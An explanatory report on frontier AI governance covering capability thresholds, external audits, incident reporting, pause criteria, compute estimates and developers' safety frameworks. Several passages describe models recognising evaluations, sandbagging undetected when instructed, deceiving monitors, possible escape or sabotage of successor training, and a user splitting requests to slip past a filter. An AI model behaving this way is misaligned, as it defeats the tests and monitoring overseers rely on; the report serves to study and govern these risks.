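# Capability thresholds, external audits, incident reporting and pause criteria in frontier AI governance

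## What the four instruments are and how they are meant to work together

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out long tasks on a computer. Since 2023, the companies that build these models and a few governments have tried to limit the damage the models could do. They rely mostly on four instruments: capability thresholds, which trigger extra duties once a model becomes dangerous enough; external audits, in which outsiders check what the developer has found and done; developers' reports of serious incidents; and pause criteria, which specify in advance when training or release stops.

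The set of frontier models changes within months. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which academic experts wrote at the request of the state's governor, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 as examples for March 2025, and newer models have long since overtaken both. Because a legal definition has to last longer, laws usually identify frontier models by training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, used to train them.

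The harms these instruments address are very large and, so far, mostly prospective. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) lists the routes the law covers: help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out with too little human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control. Anthropic's first safety policy (2023) set a much higher threshold of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Fraud, bias and fake intimate images already have well-documented victims, but they mostly fall outside these instruments. But early signs of the larger dangers have appeared. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports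 that models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

The developer of a frontier model knows far more about it than anyone else. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies often don't disclose their training data, the safety problems that came up during development or the results of internal tests. Outsiders cannot get this information by building a copy, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Companies also use models internally that are more capable than the ones they sell. Some of the secrecy has good reasons, such as keeping thieves and competitors out, but it is extensive. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, gave developers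 an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release.

But the developer may not know enough either. A model's abilities emerge in training rather than being programmed one by one, and the developer discovers them by testing. Anthropic once compared this to a car industry in which any new car might turn out to have a rocket boost. Governing frontier models therefore poses two separate problems: obtaining the information the developer has, and finding out what the developer has missed.

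### The four instruments

A threshold is a point at which a developer's duties change. A compute threshold is a set amount of training compute. The developer can work out before training starts whether a model will cross it, but compute is only a rough guide to danger. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone with a basic science education make a biological weapon. It is more closely tied to danger but much harder to measure. Developers usually state capability thresholds as if-then commitments, in which they commit to adding safeguards if tests show the ability. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as blocking dangerous answers or protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from thieves who could copy and run them. Developers publish these commitments in a safety framework, their policy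 for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk.

Checks by outsiders take two main forms. In an external evaluation, outsiders test the model, or review the developer's analysis of its risks, to judge how dangerous the model is. Some developers publish that analysis as a risk report, a periodic account of the overall risk from their models and of why they are going ahead. In a compliance audit, an independent body checks whether the developer did what its framework or the law requires. Neither check can replace the other, because a company can comply fully with a weak framework, or skip much of its own procedure and still have a model that looks safe in an evaluation. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, can see more of both the model's risks and the company's compliance. Outside checks vary in how independent they are. Bommasani and colleagues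 separate tests by the developer and its contractors from third-party work free of commercial ties, and they want the public to know how long evaluators had the model, whether the developer paid them and what they were free to disclose.

Incident reporting picks up problems that testing missed. The designers of a reporting system must decide which events count, what a report contains, who must file it and who receives it. In frontier AI law, these events are called critical safety incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed a draft of SB 53 that listed four kinds: theft of or tampering with a model's weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control that causes injury or damage, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's monitoring, except in a test designed to provoke it. The theft and the deception count even if nobody is harmed,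 so reports of them can serve as warnings.

A pause criterion is a condition, stated in advance, under which training, internal use or release of a model stops. It applies when a model has crossed a threshold but the required safeguards do not exist yet. Withholding release is sometimes not enough, because a thief can steal an unreleased model and a model might escape during internal use. Anthropic's 2023 policy therefore distinguished the risks of using a model from the risks of merely having one, and it tied training to security and release to protection against misuse. Developers fix the condition beforehand because a pause is expensive while rivals carry on. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford one. Competition also raises the question of whether a developer should count only its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what other developers' models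 already create. In 2023 Anthropic refused to do so, on the grounds that a danger from other companies' models did not make the same danger acceptable in its own.

### An imaginary model

Suppose a company is training a model named Larch, and its framework has a threshold for biological weapons. Two-thirds of the way through training, a test for that threshold comes back positive. The testers had split volunteers with some biology education into two groups and given only one group access to Larch, and that group did better at planning the production of a pathogen. Following the steps of Anthropic's 2023 policy, the company checks whether the stronger security is ready. If it is, the company turns it on and continues training. Otherwise, the company stops training and works out whether the test was too cautious or the danger is real.

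That judgement leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Anthropic (2026), reviewing its own policy, described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they end. Larch's developer can interpret Larch's result either way, and one interpretation would mean months of delay.

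So an outside team repeats the test. It finds that the company had tested a version of Larch trained to refuse dangerous requests, and that the refusals had lowered the score. Without the refusals, Larch scores well past the threshold. The company completes the security work, resumes training, builds a filter for dangerous questions and answers, and releases the model. Later, an auditor checks the records to see whether training really stopped until the security work was done.

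Four months after the release, staff notice in the logs that a user got past the filter by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, a weakness Bengio and colleagues describe in real safeguards. Nobody has been harmed, but the company reports the incident to the authority. Other developers have reason to want to know about it, because a trick that works on one model often works on others. The company's framework allows it to offer Larch only while the filter withstands attack by experts. The filter no longer does, so the pause criterion applies. The company stops taking new customers for Larch, tightens the limits for existing ones, and holds back Larch's successor, which uses the same filter, until a repaired filter passes.

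Removing any one of the four instruments causes a different failure. Without a threshold, the outside team's finding has no agreed consequence, and the company can debate it while training continues. Without outside auditors, the company judges its own results when it has the most to lose from a bad one. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this incentive in Anthropic's case. Crossing a higher threshold would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it crossed. Without incident reporting, outsiders keep trusting the filter because it passed its tests before release. That trust has become harder to justify because, as Bengio and colleagues find, models more often distinguish tests from real use, so tests can miss dangerous abilities. Without a pause criterion, the authorities may have an accurate account of the danger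 while the model stays on sale.

Bengio and colleagues call this kind of layering defence in depth and compare it to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in the next. Layers protect best when they fail independently, but these four instruments all rely on the developer, which runs the first test, decides what the evaluators may see, is usually the first to notice an incident, and carries out the pause. If the developer hides or misjudges a problem, all four can fail at once. Their protection therefore depends a good deal on whether anyone else can require the developer to test, disclose or pause.

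### How binding a commitment is

A commitment is binding if someone other than the party that made it can enforce it, with a consequence for breach. Commitments about frontier models fall into four levels, and only the top two are binding.

| Rung (lowest first) | Who sets the limit | Who can loosen it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intention | The company, in general terms | The company, at any time | Criticism |
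| Published policy | The company, in detail | The company, by issuing a new version | Criticism, with the text as evidence |
| Law that makes the company follow its own policy | The company | The company, if it follows the law's rules for changes | A legal penalty |
| Law that sets the limit itself | Legislature or regulator | Legislature or regulator | A legal penalty or an order to stop |

Outsiders can hold a company to its published policy only until the company changes it. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, and the company had dropped its original commitment to pause. A law that enforces a company's own policy only partly solves this problem. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that the draft of SB 53 set no standards for the policy. Under the draft, a developer could therefore loosen its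 own limits without breaking the law, as long as it published the new text and a justification within 30 days.

The company controls the limit on every rung except the top one, where the law sets it. But Bengio and colleagues note that legislation takes years, while the best models improve from month to month, so a legal limit may be set at the wrong level by the time it applies. A higher rung also doesn't guarantee a better rule, since a strict voluntary policy that a company keeps will protect people better than a lax legal limit. The four instruments can be on different rungs. In California, the law requires companies to report incidents, while the conditions for a pause are whatever the company has written down.

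### Where the instruments came from

The published policy came first. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, suggested the idea, and in September 2023 Anthropic became the first major developer to adopt it. Anthropic modeled its policy on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens, with stricter precautions at each level. Because the higher levels concerned models that nobody had built, Anthropic defined the next level in detail and promised to define each later one before reaching it. It hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that governments would act as models crossed thresholds. In 2026 Anthropic judged the results mixed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months (Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed in all), but the thresholds had produced little agreement about the risks and US federal policy had hardly moved.

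At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to publish safety frameworks and to say at what point a risk would be intolerable, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. If they could not keep a risk below that point, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The wording is strong, but this is the weakest kind of commitment, a stated intention to write a policy, and no one enforces it. The UK government also announced that 27 nations at the summit had agreed to develop shared thresholds.

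California's legislature passed *SB 1047* in 2024. The bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required a yearly independent audit from 2026. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down, and created a state board to oversee the field. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wanted "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors. He objected mainly to the bill's scope, which he feared would create a false sense of security. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though he thought smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and it took no account of where a model was used.

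Newsom asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of what the state should do instead. The resulting California Report of June 2025 (Bommasani et al.) took no position on any bill. It adopted the principle of "trust but verify", which meant trusting developers to know their technology best while making sure that independent people could confirm their claims. The report drew this principle partly from the history of other industries. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy while the company stressed uncertainty in public, and tobacco companies confirmed the harm of smoking in their own research while paying for campaigns to cast doubt on it. On this view, disclosure is not enough when the company that holds the evidence also decides how to present it. The report therefore recommended outside assessment,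 legal protection for researchers who could otherwise be banned under a company's terms of service, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harmful events.

The comparison has limits. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the oil and tobacco companies' motives to AI developers. A larger difference is that the oil companies had an answer and kept it quiet, while an AI developer in Anthropic's zone of ambiguity has no firm answer. Access to ExxonMobil's files would have settled much of the question. Verifying a frontier model's safety may require tests that nobody has run yet, which makes it a research task as well as an inspection.

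SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, put much of the California Report into law. Developers write their own frameworks, and the state can hold them to what they wrote. The law still sets its scope by size, which Newsom had criticised a year before, and most of its duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar approaches. Singer and colleagues regard the law as a first step and want California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Pause criteria had the weakest start of the four instruments. None of the report's eight principles deals with when training or release should stop, and SB 53 leaves that decision to the companies.

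## How a capability threshold is defined and tested

A capability threshold, such as the one for biological weapons, usually begins as one sentence in a developer's safety framework. Nobody can directly measure whether a model has crossed it, since the only full proof would be a weapon. Developers therefore describe a threat, work out which ability a model would need to contribute to it, choose a test that stands in for that ability, set a pass line, allow a margin for error, and then decide what to do about the result. An error at any step carries through to the decision.

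### The steps in the case of biological weapons

The threat scenario specifies who the attacker is, what they want to do and what help is already available. Most large developers use nearly the same scenario for biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the developers' industry body, compared the frameworks of six member companies. All six focus on whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific training obtain, produce or use a biological threat, compared with other available resources. "Significantly" has no agreed meaning, so each developer uses its own judgement.

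Some developers compare the model with the tools of a fixed year, such as 2021 or 2023, and others with whatever is public at the time. If the baseline moves, each new model may add only a little help while the total help available grows a lot. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparing new models with earlier AI systems can gradually normalise intolerable risks. A fixed year avoids this, though the Frontier Model Forum thinks it may prove too rigid as the surrounding risks change.

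Next, the developer looks for the bottleneck, the part of the task that stops most would-be attackers today. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI hypothesizes that one of the main bottlenecks is learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge (what people learn by doing rather than reading) and working out why an experiment failed. If the main obstacle is instead getting materials or access to a laboratory, a model could pass every troubleshooting test without making an attack much more likely.

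The test that most closely resembles the threat is an uplift study, which compares people with and without access to the model, as in the imaginary case of Larch. In the version the Frontier Model Forum describes, novices attempt a simulation of the key steps. These studies are slow, so developers rely heavily on question sets they can run in hours. OpenAI used four such sets for the novice threshold, along with earlier laboratory studies and experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model.

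The passing score is usually based on how human experts scored on the same test. For three of its four tests, OpenAI used the score that only the top fifth of experts reached.

| Test | Where the pass line comes from | Pass line | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols, 108 questions | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
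| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, 60 questions | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols, 156 questions | 12 scientists with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

These lines are partly a matter of convention. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, another 2026 model, Anthropic used the same virology test but set its line at the experts' average of 22.1%. Both companies' models scored far above both lines, so the difference had no effect. But a model that scored 25% would have exceeded Anthropic's line and not the other company's. Even a model that beats most virologists may not be much use to a novice, who has to know what to ask and carry out the instructions by hand.

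A safety margin allows for what the test missed and for what may change before the next test. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that thresholds need margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A developer can set the test's cutoff below the level it considers dangerous, or it can treat doubtful results as evidence of danger, as OpenAI did when it counted every refusal as a correct answer.

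Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold still takes judgement. Astra cleared three of the four lines, and OpenAI treated it as having reached the novice threshold, which the company calls "High". OpenAI described this decision as a precaution and said that further laboratory studies might reverse it.

### Why developers rarely state thresholds as risks

Some other industries set limits on the risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example of aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet that flies 100 million hours a year would average one such failure every ten years. Regulators elsewhere use looser criteria, such as requiring a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" or requiring the best available technology.

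A limit of this kind for AI would be a maximum probability of, for example, a mass-casualty attack that a model made possible. Outsiders could then see whether a company had relaxed its standards. Stelling and colleagues point out that without such a limit, a company defines acceptable risk implicitly through the safeguards it chooses. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

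Capability thresholds are a compromise, since developers can measure abilities more easily than risk. Aircraft engineers can estimate the probability of failure by testing parts until they break and by drawing on records of millions of flights. No comparable data exist for AI-assisted biological attacks, so any estimate of their probability would rest mostly on expert guesses.

### Compute thresholds

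A developer can estimate a model's training compute with a short formula:

C = 6ND

Here C is the number of FLOP, N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, which comes to 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, or 4N. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

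C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That amount of compute falls between the EU and US thresholds. Toh and Jain (2026) explain in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, while a 2023 US executive order required reports above 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but California's SB 53 also uses 10^26.

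The main advantage of compute is that the developer knows both N and D before training begins. A compute threshold also doesn't require agreement on what counts as dangerous knowledge of biology. An outsider can check the developer's compute total against the hardware. If 16,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run above takes about 65 days, so a developer that claimed a much smaller total would have to explain what else the chips were used for in that time.

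For the same reason, compute is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is. Toh and Jain note that the relationship between compute and ability changes as training methods become more efficient. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. Two years later, a developer could match the model above with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the European compute threshold, and the new model would be just as dangerous. A fixed threshold also covers more models as budgets grow, including some no longer near the frontier.

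The formula, with D as the size of the original dataset, also leaves out later training. It covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This takes compute too, much of it to generate the attempts, so a total that leaves it out will be too low. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from later training and from letting a model use more compute while it answers. Compute used for answering isn't training compute. Two models with the same total can therefore differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how their developers used it. Toh and Jain conclude that compute should set only a minimum level of scrutiny, and that tests of dangerous abilities should carry more weight for the strongest models.

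### How much a score can prove

A score below the pass line on a test of ability may not show that the model's true success rate is below it, because the tasks are only a sample of those the developer could have chosen, and another sample could have given a different score. Suppose Larch completes 27 of 60 tasks, or 45%, and the pass line is 50%. The standard error of a proportion p on n tasks is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, here about 6.4 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 32% to 58%. A model whose true success rate was exactly 50% would score 27 or lower about a quarter of the time.

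So the result doesn't establish that Larch is below the line. To show that with the same confidence, the developer would need the same 45% on about 380 tasks, or a score of at most 22 on these 60, which amounts to a safety margin of 13 percentage points. Repeating the same 60 tasks many times would not help much, because repetition averages out the model's inconsistency but not the luck in the choice of tasks.

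What happens after a 45% result then depends largely on the burden of proof. If the developer must show that the model is below the threshold, 45% is a failure and the safeguards apply. The developer can continue without them if it has to act only on proof that the model is above the threshold.

The human side of the comparison is also uncertain. In OpenAI's test of unpublished protocols, the pass line was the top-fifth score among 12 people, so it depends on two or three of them. Expert ratings can rest on even fewer people. Three chemistry experts rated how much help Mythos 5.1 gave with a catastrophic scenario, on a scale from 0 to 4. According to Anthropic, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably fell short of the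 company's higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. But it objected to how much the finding depended on the subjective views of possibly fewer than ten experts.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. OpenAI therefore describes its results as a lower bound on what Astra can do.

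Refusals, which hid Larch's ability in the earlier example, can distort a score by more than the sampling error. On OpenAI's 60-question test, Astra's raw score was 63%, well below the 80% line. Counting refusals and evasive answers as correct added 16 questions and raised the score to 90%. Astra's real ability could lie anywhere in between. Developers try to avoid this problem by testing a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse. That version is also closer to what a determined attacker might have. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a downloadable model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200 of compute.

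The helpful-only version is an imperfect substitute for the finished model. Anthropic used an early one for much of its biology testing of Mythos 5.1 and found that it still occasionally refused or underperformed. The company also suspected that some weaknesses that counted against the model, such as poor judgement about research plans, were worse in this version than in the finished one. This modestly lowered its confidence in its conclusion.

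Test results also depend on the resources a model is given. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to analyse and design RNA sequences, and their scores were compared with those of 57 people who had two to three hours for the same task. Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which the outside reviewers priced at $50. They estimated that the people had received two to ten times more resources than the model, and asked Anthropic to show how scores changed with a larger budget. Anthropic had run a related experiment that gave the model a longer time limit, twice the tokens and eight graded attempts by an earlier model. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the larger budget, but the standard test clearly did not reach the model's limit.

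### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models score so high on it that it can no longer tell them apart. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how much further the ability goes. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

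OpenAI thinks two of its four novice biology tests may be saturated, and it may retire them. In AI research, recent Claude models have beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests, and the company did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. It now relies mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model and on measures of how fast its own research is moving. This evidence bears more directly on whether a model has reached the threshold, but outsiders can't reproduce it, and Anthropic has withheld many of the measures because it considers them sensitive.

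Harder tests take time to build and can resemble the real threat less closely. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced three tests for its highest biological threshold, which covers helping experts with novel weapons. The tests use unpublished laboratory data to keep the answers out of the training data. For safety, however, the underlying experiments used harmless materials, such as viruses that cannot reproduce, and OpenAI says one of them is less relevant to the threat than the problem it stands in for. OpenAI had no human scores for setting the pass lines, so it relied largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it called the lines preliminary. Astra scored below all of them.

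### Models that recognise a test

Threshold tests assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell the two situations apart by showing them transcripts of tests and of real use and asking which was which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Needham and colleagues (2025) had found scores of up to 0.83, but they used different transcripts, so the higher scores may not mean that models have improved. There is better evidence of a trend within *EvalDetectBench*, where the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

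Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. Evaluators can look for spontaneous recognition in a model's written reasoning. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites such recognition in roughly 9% of transcripts for Claude Opus 4.7 in one of Anthropic's tests. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, found much higher rates in Astra. Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At the highest level, Astra's rate was 50.6%. The tests differed, so these figures cannot be used to rank the companies. They may also be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

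It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments with mixed results. In a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, inserting or deleting thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. But Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. In OpenAI's simulation of about 54,000 coding tasks, Astra took 53% fewer seriously unwanted actions than its predecessor. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. So the tasks in which a model mentioned a test don't explain the improvement, though unspoken recognition still could.

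The problem is worst for tests of how a model tends to behave, because a model that detects that it is being watched can behave well for the test. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

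To appear less capable on a test of biological knowledge, a model would have to get answers wrong on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, it could do so without being caught by monitors built to detect it. This doesn't show that Astra would sandbag without being told to, but it makes a low score from such a model weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

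### What developers do when a test cannot rule out danger

When a developer cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it usually acts as if the model had. In an early example, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave meaningful help towards biological weapons, so it released the model under the stricter safeguards that its policy required for that ability (*System card*, 2025). According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies did the same with new models in 2025. By 2026 this had become routine for the novice threshold. OpenAI treats Astra as over it. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident either way about Mythos 5.1, and "conservatively" assumes the model has the ability.

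OpenAI followed the same course with cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", its highest level. It tightened security and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September, after more tests and expert assessments, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at that level. If the company had waited for proof, it would have worked for more than three weeks under safeguards that were too weak.

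A model crosses Anthropic's higher biological threshold if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It still restricted access to some advanced biology abilities, and did the same for Mythos 5.1. These restrictions give the public part of the protection without a formal finding that either model crossed the threshold, but Anthropic alone decides which part.

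When a developer treats an unclear test result as a positive one, safety depends on whether the filters and security hold, and the developer has less reason to find out how far past the threshold the model is. Anthropic says that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold when the relevant protections are already in place. This is a sensible use of effort if the protections work. If suitable safeguards don't exist yet, taking this precaution means holding the model back.

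## Capability thresholds in company safety policies

Whether a developer holds a model back depends on its own safety framework. These frameworks include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. They differ on which dangers need a threshold and on what the company must do when a model reaches one. Companies revise these documents often, so the current rules may differ from those in the older versions discussed below.

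| Company and version | Risks with thresholds | What a threshold triggers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | The company's own plan, plus recommendations it doesn't promise to follow | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | "High": safeguards before release. "Critical": safeguards during development too | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee oversees |
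| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Stronger security, and a safety case before release | Internal governance bodies |
| Meta, February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks | "High": no release. "Critical": development stops | Senior leadership |
| xAI, August 2025 | Help with weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control | Safeguards that keep test results within set limits | Company staff |

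The frameworks are most similar on biology, where most large developers share the novice threshold described earlier. Anthropic's version covers significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and OpenAI's version uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline.

The companies' policies differ most on cyberattacks. OpenAI's has two thresholds for them, and OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the higher one. Anthropic's has none. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed even the earlier references to cyber operations without explaining why, and they suggest that Anthropic may have come to think a catastrophe from cyberattacks is unlikely. Anthropic still tests for hacking ability and restricts it, though no threshold in its policy requires this. It found Mythos 5.1 stronger in this area than any model it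 had released before, and it gives only vetted users the version with looser limits.

Two of the other frameworks defined thresholds in unusual ways. In August 2025, xAI aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. This target limits how often the safeguards fail, so a model of any ability can meet it by refusing. Outsiders can check such a number more easily than a phrase like "significantly help", but it doesn't show when the underlying ability is growing. Meta's top threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a rival's release of a similar model could put Meta's model back below the threshold.

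Competitors also affect what companies promise. OpenAI's 2025 version allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly. Google DeepMind wrote that its security measures would be worth much less if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Anthropic's first policy had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival close to causing a catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version widened this to any competitor that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The third version, in force since February 2026, is built around this concern.

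### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current on 2 December, when Anthropic last updated its policy page. The core of the policy is a table of four thresholds. For each one, Anthropic states what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

Anthropic already assumes that its best models have reached the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. It promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, which it calls ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level"). These include filters for dangerous exchanges, exemptions for vetted users, payments to outsiders who find ways past the filters, and security against theft. The recommendation for the industry is that a developer should be able to make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become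 significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. It doesn't prescribe specific measures. Anthropic expects to meet this standard too, but doesn't guarantee it.

The second threshold is the higher biological one, which also covers chemical weapons. It is for models that can replace rare experts, of whom there may be only hundreds, and it applies to novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic considers how much a model would help a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, compared with the best AI available in 2023. The company plans to extend protections at least as strong as today's to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on how to detect the most worrying threats. But it recommends that the industry have safeguards that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get past. That would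 probably require security at about Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, a level that Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by state-level attackers. A model could therefore pass this threshold and stay on sale with weaker security than Anthropic recommends for the industry.

The threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. It applies when people rely heavily on a model that has wide access to sensitive systems and could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic thinks the nearest example is a model working inside an AI company, where it could tamper with its successor's training or with the evidence about its safety. Anthropic promises to report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the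 resulting risk. In September 2026 it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

The fourth threshold covers AI that automates research, including AI research. It is the hardest to define and the only one whose status changed in November 2026.

Anthropic no longer lists in advance the tests that will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, or the exact safeguards for future models. It found such lists too rigid, whereas a "strong argument" can be adapted to new evidence. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes an argument strong. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, but under its own policy it makes that decision itself.

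### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic separates its plans from its recommendations because it competes with other developers, and the total risk depends on all of them. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

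Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real, and they came to view the new policy more favourably. They also point out that under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and adds more if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause as part of the same change. In their view, it could still have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level. Those promises would put it at little disadvantage even if no rival copied them.

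An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on competitors:

- Anthropic has a model past the automated-research threshold, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
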